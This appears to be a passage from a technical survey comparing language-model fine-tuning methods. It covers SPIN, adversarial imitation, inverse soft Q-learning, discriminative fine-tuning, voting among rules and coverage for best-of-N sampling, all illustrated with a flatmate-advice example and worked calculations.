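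The main experiments also "whiten" the features, rescaling them so that no direction dominates. With four samples per prompt and thousands of features, whitening makes any two different samples count as completely unlike each other, so the diversity term penalises only exact repeats. Four wordings of the same advice incur no penalty, and neither does a mix of two pieces of advice and two questions. Jelassi and colleagues note that the whitened reward doesn't correspond to any particular loss, so the 60/40 result needn't hold for it.

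They also drew the samples at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the model's distribution. In the unwhitened calculation, training would stop when the samples split 60/40, and the model's own probabilities would then be about 56/44. GEM flattens a model in much the same way.

For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 100,000 programming requests with reference solutions, the best results for each method were:

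| Training | Coding tests, greedy | Coding tests, pass@16 | Loss on held-out references |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Energy-Based Fine-Tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |
| Reinforcement learning on unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |

The last column is surprising because Energy-Based Fine-Tuning reached a lower cross-entropy loss than training on cross-entropy directly. Most runs added a little cross-entropy to the objective, but the method also did better than cross-entropy training in runs without it. Jelassi and colleagues explain that whitened matching approximates the forward KL divergence when the model's distribution is already close to the writers'. That explains why the two objectives agree, but not why Energy-Based Fine-Tuning does better on new data.

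It is also unclear how much the gain depends on comparing meaning. Features from a network with random weights worked only modestly worse, and features from a larger pretrained model did not improve results further.

On raw code without instructions, where there are no unit tests to supply a reward, greedy accuracy rose from 50.4% with cross-entropy to 54.8%. In translation, greedy output improved slightly, from 0.717 to 0.725 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, and the best of 16 samples scored 0.795 under both methods.

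### A model that plays against its last version

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, compares each reference directly with an answer from the model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already gone through ordinary fine-tuning. In each round, the current model writes an answer y′ to every prompt. A new version then trains to raise the reference y relative to y′, with the loss

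log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t = λ log [p_new(y)/p_old(y)] − λ log [p_new(y′)/p_old(y′)]

The new version writes the answers for the next round. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent the result and training finds the optimum, each round changes the distribution to

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × [p_writers(y)/p_old(y)]^(1/λ)

Suppose the old model gives direct advice 90% of the time and λ is 2. The share of direct advice falls to 79% after one round, 70% after two and 65% after three, approaching the writers' 60%. A question counts as a winner if a writer wrote it and as a loser if the model did. The model asks questions less often than the writers do, so questions win more often than they lose until the model's share matches the writers'.

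The formula removes many more answers when there is only one reference. The writers' probability for every other string is then zero, so one ideal round removes the question and every other wording of the advice. Real training doesn't go nearly that far, and references for similar prompts can help preserve the question, as they can with cross-entropy.

Chen and colleagues give an example where the sampled answer was worse than the reference. A user asks how most commuters travel in Southampton. The reference answer is buses, with a caveat about having no current data, while the model's answer gives exact percentages that seem made up. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer no longer contained percentages. But SPIN doesn't measure quality, so it would treat a good question about the flatmate the same way it treated those percentages.

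In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 prompts from a dataset of conversations written by OpenAI models. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, and the first round added 2.7 points. Further passes of ordinary fine-tuning added less than a point.

The choice of starting model seems to matter. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, applied SPIN's loss directly to a pretrained model. The resulting model averaged 57.8 on seven tests, compared with 61.8 for ordinary fine-tuning, and did especially badly at following precise instructions. Guo and colleagues fixed the sampled answers in advance, so the experiment did not test SPIN's repeated rounds.

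### How a discriminator can lose a kind of answer

Adversarial imitation uses a separate network, the discriminator, to estimate whether text came from a writer or from the model. The model earns a reward for text that the discriminator attributes to a writer. Both networks keep training, and in theory they stop when the discriminator can do no better than chance.

Suppose the writers give direct advice 60% of the time and ask a question the other 40%, while the model gives direct advice 90% of the time. In an equal mix of their answers, a piece of direct advice has a 40% chance of being a writer's (0.6/1.5), and a question has an 80% chance (0.4/0.5). A discriminator that outputs these probabilities scores questions higher, so the model learns to ask more of them. Once the model matches the writers' 60/40 split, both kinds of answer score 50%.

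But if the discriminator stayed fixed at those scores, the model would do best by asking a question every time, because a fixed score always favours one kind of answer unless there is an exact tie. A retrained discriminator would then favour direct advice, and the model could switch back to giving it. Feature matching instead targets an average over answers, and with suitable features only a mixture of answers can match that average.

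A kind of answer that becomes rare is also hard to recover. The model gets rewards only for answers it samples, so the average push towards questions is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the model asks a question. If q falls to 0.1%, that factor is about 0.001, however high the discriminator would score a question. Cross-entropy trained on the ten writers' answers would still push the question's logit up by about 0.4, because the references include questions whether or not the model samples any.

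Having only one reference per prompt makes the problem worse, because a discriminator that has memorised the reference can reject every other answer. If it has instead learned across many prompts that writers often ask questions, it may also accept answers that ask questions here.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested adversarial imitation on T5 and PaLM 2, two families of Google models. With T5, they had to start from a model trained with cross-entropy and keep cross-entropy in the loss. They found the method very hard to stabilise with PaLM 2. They also cite an earlier finding that adversarial text generators worked only when sampled at a temperature of 1.

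Researchers have kept working on discriminators, and Jelassi and colleagues describe two examples from 2025. Generative Adversarial Post-Training updates a discriminator alongside a model that plays music with people, to stop the model from exploiting flaws in its reward. RARO uses a discriminator to infer rewards from experts' written reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues also mention a 2026 method that trains small probes to detect made-up claims from a model's activations. A probe for one fault wouldn't penalise a good question just for being unlike the reference, but a model can't learn anything else about good answers from it.

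### Inverse reinforcement learning without samples

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations and finds a policy that does well by it. Wulfmeier and colleagues show that one version, inverse soft Q-learning, can work with the references alone. The loss for each reference token is

−log p(token) + λr², where r = v + log p(token) − γv′

Here v is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits at the current position, v′ is the same quantity at the next position, γ is a discount for later tokens, and r is the model's implicit reward for the token. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a positive λ adds the squared term, which links each token to the ones that follow.

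There are no sampled answers to count as negatives. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token and v′ is zero, the best split in the flatmate example is about 58/42 at λ = 0.1 and 55/45 at λ = 0.5. The penalty makes the model's split slightly more even than the writers', as GEM does. But if direct advice is the only reference, the best split is still 100/0.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared this method with cross-entropy on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. With this method, task scores rose a little and the overlap between samples, measured by Self-BLEU, fell more clearly. Cross-entropy overfitted on the smallest set of news summaries, but this method did not.

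Adding the model's own samples made its answers considerably more varied but barely more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a language model has less to gain than a robot from practising on its own mistakes, since a robot that drifts off course can learn to steer back but a language model can't delete a bad token.

### Lowering the probability of the model's own samples

Discriminative Fine-Tuning works quite differently from Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the token-weighting method from the previous section, though both are abbreviated DFT. Guo and colleagues want training to lower the probability of bad answers as well as raise that of the reference. Their example is a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, where the right and wrong answers differ only in the last token. Cross-entropy already lowers the wrong token's logit, so the example shows at most that cross-entropy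 can lower it too little.

For a reference y, their loss is

−log p(y | x) + τ log Σ p(y′ | x)^(1/τ)

where the sum covers every possible answer y′. The first part is ordinary fine-tuning. With unlimited data, the model settles at the writers' frequencies raised to the power τ. If each kind of flatmate answer had only one wording, τ = 0.8 would turn 60/40 into 58/42, so the exact objective doesn't suppress good alternatives that appear in the references. It works like GEM applied to whole answers.

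At τ = 1, the probabilities in the sum add up to 1, so the logarithm is zero and only ordinary fine-tuning remains. Yet τ = 1 was the best setting in both of Guo and colleagues' experiments, so any benefit there must come from how they estimate the sum. Lowering every answer in proportion to its probability has no net effect, but a program can't list every answer, so it samples a few from the original model and lowers those. In the experiment on general requests, each update used two samples per prompt and the whole run used four, too few for the effects to cancel reliably. The probability of the sampled answers fell during training.

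A variant that needs less compute replaces the total log-probability with the average per token and drops the correction for how likely each sample was. It therefore treats every sampled answer as wrong and pushes down hardest on the most plausible ones. Suppose one sample is a good question with an average log-probability of −1 per token, and another is poor advice with −2. With the variant's τ of 0.3, about 97% of the downward push falls on the good question.

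Guo and colleagues tried to get worse samples by telling the original model that it was "an unhelpful assistant". They call the results only potentially bad and didn't check them. The instruction helped slightly, with an average score of 62.8 compared with 62.4 for either no instruction or a request to be truthful. On open-ended prompts, a model given an instruction like this might still produce acceptable answers, and the method would make those less likely too.

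Gains over ordinary fine-tuning were modest. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went from 77.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K, and its average on the seven general tests went from 61.8 to 62.8. For an instruction-tuned Llama model, that average went from 67.6 to 69.4.

Stable training depended on keeping a running average of the estimated sum for each prompt. Without it, the Mistral model's average score fell to 52.5 and its GSM8K score to 22%. SimPO, a preference-training loss, did worse on the same sampled answers. It lowered the probability of the reference answers as well as the samples, and the GSM8K score fell to 2.6%. Even with ordinary fine-tuning added, the average score was only 60.1. Lowering the probability of a model's own answers can apparently do more damage than losing a few good alternatives.

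### When a teacher supplies the probabilities

A teacher model can assess a student model's sampled answer without comparing it with a single reference. In on-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues described in 2024, the student generates an answer and the teacher computes probabilities for the next token at each step. Training then reduces a divergence between the student's and teacher's distributions, often the reverse KL divergence.

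Suppose 60% of the teacher's answers are direct advice and 40% are questions, while the student's split is 90/10. The reverse divergence is the average of log [p_student(y)/p_teacher(y)] over answers y sampled from the student. If each kind of answer has only one wording, this log ratio is 0.41 for direct advice and −1.39 for a question. Training lowers the student's probability of giving direct advice and raises its probability of giving a question. It rewards a good question even if the original dataset contained only direct advice.

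A student ends at the teacher's 60/40 split if it can represent that split, but otherwise it may settle on a single kind of answer, as in the German translation example. Reverse KL is also slow to raise the probability of a kind of answer the student rarely gives, even when the teacher supplies its full distribution. If the student asks a question 1% of the time, the gradient on the logit of "Have" is about 0.04 in size, compared with 0.39 under forward KL.

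The ideal results for the flatmate request differ mainly in the last column:

| Method | References from all ten writers | One reference, direct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-Based Fine-Tuning, without whitening | 60/40 | 100/0 |
| SPIN | 60/40 | 100/0 |
| Inverse soft Q-learning, λ = 0.1 | 58/42 | 100/0 |
| Discriminative Fine-Tuning, τ = 0.8 | 58/42 | 100/0 |
| On-policy distillation | the teacher's split | the teacher's split |

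The table shows the prompt in isolation, but training on similar prompts can bring the one-reference results closer to 60/40. Distillation avoids the problem only if the teacher gives both kinds of answer.

### Costs, and tests with one right answer

Generating text one token at a time is slow, so methods that sample during training take the longest. For code, a pass of Energy-Based Fine-Tuning took about 36 hours, compared with half an hour for ordinary fine-tuning, although Jelassi and colleagues describe their program as under-optimised. SPIN and Discriminative Fine-Tuning can generate their samples in batches beforehand. Discriminative Fine-Tuning took 1.3 hours to generate its samples and 9.2 hours to train on four processors, compared with 7.3 hours for ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO, a common form of preference training.

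Inverse soft Q-learning added the least time to each update. Compared with cross-entropy, an update took 4% longer for the smallest T5 model and 31% longer for the largest. An adversarial update of the largest model, including sampling, took about three times as long as a cross-entropy update.

The gains in these studies aren't directly comparable. SPIN started from a model that had already been fine-tuned, while Discriminative Fine-Tuning mostly started from a pretrained one, and the tests differed. None of the comparisons included ordinary fine-tuning that used the same amount of compute on more references, which also improve a model.

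Most of the tests also have one right answer or a reference to match. The SPIN and Discriminative Fine-Tuning results come mainly from multiple-choice questions, mathematics and checkable instructions. On such tests, lowering the probability of other answers is usually harmless, because most of them are wrong. The coding tests for Energy-Based Fine-Tuning allow many correct programs, but pass@16 doesn't measure how many different ones a model finds.

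Of these studies, only the one by Wulfmeier and colleagues measured variety directly. It used Self-BLEU, which compares wording, so its results don't show whether the model kept different kinds of answer. Also, neither summaries nor mathematics problems involve a choice like the one between advising and asking.

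## If one good answer is enough, must the model copy its writers?

A user who wants help with her flatmate needs only one good answer, but most of the methods described so far aim to match the writers' distribution of answers, or a sharper or flatter version of it. Joshi and colleagues study a model that only has to answer as well as its writers do, and prove that it can sometimes succeed where maximum likelihood fails.

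The goal is for the model to earn nearly as much reward, on average, as the writers. If the writers' answers earn an average reward of V, the model's answers to new prompts must earn at least V − ε on average, where ε is a small tolerance. If the writers always give acceptable answers and ε is 0.05, the model must give acceptable answers at least 95% of the time. It may always give the same answer to a prompt, or give answers that no writer gave.

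### Simple writers and simple rules

No method can learn from a limited number of answers without assuming something about where they came from. The developer can assume that the writers' behaviour is simple and work from a finite list of candidate descriptions of the writers, one of which is exactly right. Each description gives a probability for every answer to every prompt. Alternatively, the developer can assume that the rule for acceptable answers is simple and work from a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is right. The writers can then choose among the acceptable answers however they like.

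Joshi and colleagues give the example of students solving mathematics problems. Describing what makes a solution correct is a different task from describing how particular students would write their solutions. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be with a task in which a model has to find a path through a graph whose nodes are arranged in layers. The model only needs to avoid dead ends, which it can do by checking whether each node has an outgoing edge. But the training data contains only some of the valid paths, and the choice among them depends on which node numbers are odd or even across the whole graph. Finding a valid path is therefore much easier than predicting the path in the data.

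If the writers' answers are always acceptable, a short list of possible descriptions of the writers always yields an equally short list of usable rules. The developer can turn each description into a rule that accepts exactly the answers those writers might give, and a model that satisfies the rule for the actual writers also gives acceptable answers. This works even when the writers are easier to describe than good answers in general. For example, a writer who tells the same joke every time is easy to describe, while what makes a joke funny is not, but the developer can use a rule that accepts only that writer's joke.

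The conversion doesn't work as well in the other direction. Suppose a rule accepts ten answers to each prompt. Writers who follow it could choose equally often among the answers in any of 1,023 subsets. With two prompts there are more than a million combinations, and allowing unequal frequencies such as 60/40 makes the number infinite. If writers never make mistakes, a short list of rules is therefore the weaker assumption.

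Maximum likelihood works well when the list of writer descriptions is short. For writers who are always right, Joshi and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's average reward falls short of the writers' by at most

6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m

where |Π| is the number of descriptions on the list and m is the number of training answers. With a million descriptions and a δ of 0.05, about 1,050 answers are enough to keep the shortfall below 10 percentage points. For writers who sometimes make mistakes, the simplest version of the guarantee replaces this expression with its square root, and the requirement rises to about 10,500 answers. The proof works by showing that the model's distribution approaches the writers' distribution, so the model answers well because it copies well.

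### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

If only the list of rules is short, the developer still has to choose a set of distributions over which to maximise likelihood. The broadest set allows any behaviour that always satisfies one of the rules.

Suppose there are two rules for requests about flatmates. The true rule accepts only direct advice, and the other also accepts "Ignore it". The writers always give direct advice, which fits both rules. A model that gives direct advice on every training prompt has the highest possible likelihood, whatever it does on other prompts. It could answer every new prompt with "Ignore it" and still be a maximum-likelihood solution, because the second rule allows that answer. Joshi and colleagues make the set of prompts so large that nearly every test prompt is new, so this solution's accuracy is close to zero.

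They prove that maximum likelihood can lead to this solution, but not that it must, because a model that gives direct advice on every prompt has exactly the same likelihood. The failure also depends on treating every prompt separately, which a neural network with shared parameters doesn't do.

The developer could avoid the tie by allowing just one distribution for each rule, the one that gives all the acceptable answers equal probability. There are then only as many distributions as rules. But this can fail even with two rules and a single prompt.

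Let y* be "Talk to her this week". Rule 1 accepts y* and three other answers. Rule 2, which is the true rule, accepts y* and four different ones. The writer always gives y*. Under rule 1's distribution, y* has a probability of 1/4, and under rule 2's it has a probability of 1/5. After m training answers, the two likelihoods are

(1/4)^m and (1/5)^m

so maximum likelihood always picks rule 1. The model then gives y* a quarter of the time and one of rule 1's other answers, all of them wrong, the rest of the time. More data doesn't help. Rule 1's likelihood is about nine times as high as rule 2's after ten answers and about five billion times as high after a hundred. With larger acceptable sets the accuracy can be as low as one likes, because a rule that accepts s answers gives y* a probability of only 1/s.

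Yet both rules accept y*, so a model that always gives y* is right whichever rule is true.

Picking the rule with the smaller acceptable set would make sense if the writer chose at random among acceptable answers. A writer with five acceptable answers would soon give one outside rule 1's set, and rule 1's likelihood would fall to zero. The method fails here because the writer always gives y*, and neither allowed distribution can represent that habit. If the developer added "always give y*" to the list, it would have a likelihood of 1 and the method would select it immediately.

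A language model can represent that habit, and ordinary fine-tuning on this data would teach it to give y*, so the example doesn't show that fine-tuning fails in practice. It does show that a short list of rules isn't enough to make maximum likelihood work, because the result also depends on which distributions the developer allows.

Joshi and colleagues prove that even in the narrow case, a model trained by maximum likelihood on enough data gives at least one acceptable answer a probability of 1/κ or more on nearly all prompts. Here κ is the size of the largest set of acceptable answers under any rule. In the example, κ is 5 and the model gives y* a probability of 1/4. But for an essay, κ grows exponentially with length, so the guaranteed probability is tiny.

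### Voting among rules

Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that works through the training prompts one at a time, without describing the writers. It answers each prompt and then receives the writer's answer, but gets no feedback on whether its own answer was acceptable.

A simple version discards every rule that rejects an answer some writer gave, then picks the answer that the largest number of remaining rules accept. If all the remaining rules accept some answer, the learner gives it and can't be wrong. Otherwise, whatever acceptable answer the writer gives, at least one rule rejects it and is discarded. The learner therefore makes at most one fewer mistake than there are rules. That guarantee is weak when there are a million rules, and Joshi and colleagues construct cases in which this learner makes nearly half a million mistakes with that many rules.

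Their improved version gives each rule a weight, starting at 1, and picks the answer whose accepting rules have the highest total weight. After seeing the writer's answer, it changes the weights as follows:

- A rule that rejects the writer's answer gets a weight of zero.
- A rule that accepts the writer's answer but rejects the learner's has its weight doubled.
- A rule that accepts both keeps its weight.

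Suppose there are eight rules. On the flatmate request, five of them accept "Ignore it" and four accept direct advice, so the learner answers "Ignore it". The writer then gives direct advice:

| What the rules accept | Rules | Total weight before | Total weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "Ignore it" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both answers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only direct advice | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
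| All rules | 8 | 8 | 6 |

If the same request came again, direct advice would win by 6 to 2.

The total weight never rises. Doubling adds the weight of the rules that accept only the writer's answer, which is 2 in the example. Elimination removes at least the weight of the rules that accept only the learner's answer, which is 3. Elimination always removes at least as much as doubling adds, because the learner chose the answer accepted by the greatest total weight of rules.

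The true rule accepts every answer the writers give, so its weight never becomes zero. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the true rule rejects the learner's answer and accepts the writer's, so its weight doubles. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M. This can't exceed the total weight, which is never more than the number of rules, |R|. Therefore

2^M ≤ |R|, or M ≤ log₂ |R|

With eight rules the learner makes at most three mistakes, and with a million it makes at most 19. The size of the acceptable sets doesn't matter. In the example with y*, both rules vote for y* from the start, so the learner never makes a mistake.

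The proof requires only that the writers' answers are acceptable, so writers can change their habits from one prompt to the next, or even choose their answers in response to the learner's. The limit of log₂ |R| mistakes therefore holds even under the earlier schedule, in which most requests without capital letters went to the writers who like to ask questions.

To get a finished model, the developer runs the learner through the training data once and saves its weights at every step. The finished model answers each new prompt using one of the saved versions, picked at random. With a million rules and writers who are always right, about 2,650 training answers are enough to keep the error rate below 10% with 95% confidence.

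Syed and Schapire had already proposed much of this idea in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). Their method keeps weights over features that make up an unknown reward, finds the best behaviour for the weighted combination, and then updates the weights. It covers sequences of decisions with uncertain outcomes, which is a more general problem. Joshi and colleagues, who learned of it while preparing their own paper, calculate that, applied to question answering, it would need about 100 times as much data to make the shortfall ten times smaller. Their own method needs only about ten times as much when the writers are always right, and it goes through the data once instead of repeatedly.

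Neither method has to find the true rule. In the example with y*, no number of training answers would show whether rule 1 or rule 2 is correct. Joshi and colleagues argue that inverse reinforcement learning is a harder task, because demonstrations alone can't determine the reward behind the writers' choices. The adversarial methods in the previous section are more like these two methods, since their scores only have to separate the model's answers from the writers', but they have no comparable limit on mistakes.

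### From a list of rules to a language model

This method could not train a language model as it stands, because the learner has to store a weight for every rule and search all possible answers for the one with the most support. A million rules would be manageable. But if the rules are the possible settings of a neural network that scores answers, and the network has a billion parameters of 32 bits each, there are 2 to the power of 32 billion rules, far too many to store.

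The guarantee is no more useful at that scale, because it allows log₂ of that number, or 32 billion, mistakes. Joshi and colleagues call this way of counting crude because many settings of a network make nearly the same judgements. A better measure of complexity might give a useful limit, but their theorems cover only finite lists. They expect that someone could find a practical approximation, but leave open whether it would work better than ordinary fine-tuning.

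It is also unclear where the candidate rules would come from, since pretraining produces a model that generates text, not a list of rules for judging it. The guarantee holds only if the true rule is on the list. If answers that give a US suicide hotline number to users in other countries passed every rule on the list, they would pass the vote too.

The learner also doesn't help someone who needs the model to give answers in the same proportions as the writers, such as a researcher simulating survey respondents. A method that matches distributions is the natural choice for that purpose.

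Joshi and colleagues reply that even when people disagree, a model should usually give a fuller answer that expresses the uncertainty, instead of imitating a particular population. This works for the flatmate request, where one answer could explain what to do if she knows about the problem and what to do if she doesn't. It doesn't work for the survey. Their broader argument comes from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who warned against solving "a more general problem as an intermediate step". Copying the writers is such a step for a developer who wants good answers, but it is the survey researcher's goal.

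### Imperfect writers and a second answer

Real writers make mistakes, so discarding every rule that rejects a writer's answer could eliminate the true rule. Joshi and colleagues therefore give a version of the learner that raises and lowers weights by smaller factors and never sets them to zero. Its guarantee is weaker, because coming within ε of imperfect writers may take a number of training answers proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for writers who are always right.

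*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that when the writers are imperfect, a learner that gives a single answer cannot, in general, avoid the 1/ε² requirement. If the learner can give two or more answers and is scored on the best one, the requirement falls back to 1/ε.

An example with one prompt and two possible answers shows the difference. The prompt asks whether the Great Fire of London took place in 1665 or 1666, and the writers give the right year with probability ½ + 2ε. If ε is 0.02, they are right 54% of the time, and the learner has to be right at least 52% of the time. Choosing a year at random gives only 50%, so the learner has to find out from the writers' answers which year they favour, even though the majority is narrow.

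With m training answers, the share that give the right year typically varies by about 0.5/√m. The writers' lead of four percentage points over an even split is twice that variation when m is 625. Halving the tolerance ε to 0.01 reduces the lead to two points and quadruples the required m to 2,500, so the amount of data needed grows as 1/ε².

A learner that can give two answers gives both years. One of them is right, so it scores 100% without any training data, whichever year the writers favour.

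Most prompts have more than two possible answers, so even this learner needs data to find out which possibilities matter. But it can go wrong only by leaving out one that matters, and the total probability of those it hasn't seen shrinks roughly as 1/m, faster than the error in an estimated frequency, which shrinks as 1/√m.

Chakraborty and Ma's learner also gives weights to rules. It first picks the answer with the most support, then the answer with the most support among the rules that reject the first. If the first answer gives direct advice about the flatmate, the second could be a question, because rules that accept only questions would reject the first. The answers vary because of uncertainty about the rule, and the method doesn't aim to reproduce how often writers gave each answer.

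After seeing the writer's answer, the learner raises the weight of rules that accept it but reject all the learner's own answers. When there are two answers, it multiplies these weights by 1.5. It multiplies a rule's weight by 0.75 if the rule accepts at least one of the learner's answers and rejects the writer's. No weight ever reaches zero, so one bad training answer can't eliminate the true rule. (For rewards between 0 and 1, the learner applies the same method to a series of pass marks.)

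Allowing more than two answers brings a further but modest improvement. With a million rules and 95% confidence, their guarantee puts a learner that gives two answers within one percentage point of the writers after about 7,000 training answers, and a learner that gives ten after about 2,800. This guarantee assumes one true rule, fixed in advance but unknown to the learner. If the learner must do as well as the writers under every rule on the list at once, two answers still bring the requirement down to 1/ε, but more than two may not lower it further.

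The comparison favours the learner because it compares the best of the learner's several answers with a single answer from a writer. A user who receives both 1665 and 1666 still has to find out which is right. Allowing a second answer moves the hard part of the problem from the learner to whoever chooses between the answers. Chakraborty and Ma leave the effect of an unreliable chooser for later work.

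Their guarantee also allows the learner to plan its answers together, whereas developers usually measure pass@k with independent samples. A model that gives each year half the time would include the right one in two independent samples 75% of the time, which is enough in this example. It is still an open question whether independent samples are good enough in general, and whether the guarantee extends to infinite lists of rules. Chakraborty and Ma point to work by Pour and colleagues that handles some infinite lists, but for a single answer per prompt.

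### What maximum likelihood already secures

Ordinary fine-tuning may be good enough if someone will choose among several answers anyway. Chen and colleagues argue this for next-word prediction. They mainly have pretraining in mind, but their mathematical setting has one answer per prompt, as in fine-tuning. They analyse best-of-N sampling, where a developer draws N answers from the model and uses a reward function to pick the best.

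For this to work, the model doesn't have to match the writers' frequencies. It only has to avoid making good answers so rare that N samples are likely to miss them. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile,

Cov_N = probability that a writer's answer y satisfies p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

where p is the writers' distribution and q is the model's. It is the share of the writers' answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better.

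Suppose 60% of writers give direct advice, 40% ask a question, and each kind of answer has only one wording. The forward KL divergence and the coverage profile then depend on how often the model asks the question:

| Model's probability of a question | Forward KL | Cov₁₀ | Cov₁₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.18 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2.09 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.4 | 0.4 |

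A model that produces the question 1% of the time is a poor copy of the writers. But 300 samples from it include the question about 95% of the time, so if the reward function scores questions highest, the best sample will usually be one. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to do nearly as well as the writers. Conversely, they prove that for any model, there is some reward function under which the best of N samples falls short of the writers by at least half of Cov₂ₙ, the coverage profile at 2N.

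They prove in their main theorem that maximum likelihood can achieve good coverage even when its forward KL divergence is very large. The cleaning rota example shows why. Suppose one writer in a hundred suggests a rota, and a model learns from 100 answers to requests that it treats as alike. There is a 37% chance that none of the answers suggests a rota. If none does, the maximum-likelihood model gives the rota zero probability, and its forward KL divergence is infinite. But it misses only 1% of the writers' answers, so Cov_N is 0.01 for every N.

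The theorem extends this to large families of models. Whenever a model makes a training answer N times less likely than the writers do, its log-likelihood falls by at least log N relative to the writers' distribution. A model that does this to many answers is therefore very unlikely to have the highest likelihood. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on answer length, whereas the forward KL divergence often grows with length. When Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs of three lengths, the final divergence grew roughly in proportion to length, but coverage at N = 16 stayed about the same.

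The failure with y* also looks less serious when measured by coverage. Maximum likelihood chose rule 1, so the model gives the good answer, y*, only a quarter of the time. But ten samples include y* about 94% of the time, and a checker that knew the true rule could pick it out. Larger acceptable sets require many more samples. If rule 1 accepted a million answers, a million samples would include y* only about 63% of the time.

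### When a lower loss means worse coverage

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two classes of graph that made up 90% and 10% of the data. Where there was a choice of route, the reference paths in the two classes followed opposite rules. The prompt contained enough information to tell the classes apart, but doing so was too hard for the model during fine-tuning. As training went on, the loss, measured by forward KL divergence, kept falling, but coverage first improved and then got worse.

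A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, A and B. A is right for 90% of prompts and B for the other 10%, but the model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If it gives each answer a probability of 50%, every right answer is half as likely as it should be, and the divergence is 0.69. If it learns the 90/10 split instead, the divergence falls to 0.33, but on a tenth of the prompts the right answer has a probability of only 10%. The chance that five samples include the right answer, averaged over all prompts, falls from 97% to 94%, though the chance that a single sample is right rises from 50% to 82%.

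A developer who plans to sample many answers therefore shouldn't always keep the version of a model with the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between saved versions. For each pair, they compute the share of held-out references to which one version gives at least N times as much probability as the other. The winner is the version whose worst result against any rival is best. In the simplified example with N = 5, the even model wins because it gives a tenth of the references five times as much probability as the 90/10 model does. The 90/10 model gives every reference less than twice as much probability as the even model does. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked versions that did better with repeated sampling than the version with the lowest divergence.

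The main theorem assumes that some available model matches the writers' distribution exactly. This is close to assuming that the writers are simple, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens when only the rule is simple. Chen and colleagues also construct a case where no available model matches the data. Only one of the two models covers everything the writers do, and maximum likelihood picks the other at least a quarter of the time. The loss of coverage is small, and they take other results as evidence that a poor match affects coverage less than it affects the KL divergence.

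A perfect coverage profile also provides no information about acceptable answers that no writer gives, such as a draft message to the flatmate. The developer still needs a reward function that scores good answers above bad ones, which is harder to get for advice than for a program that can be tested.
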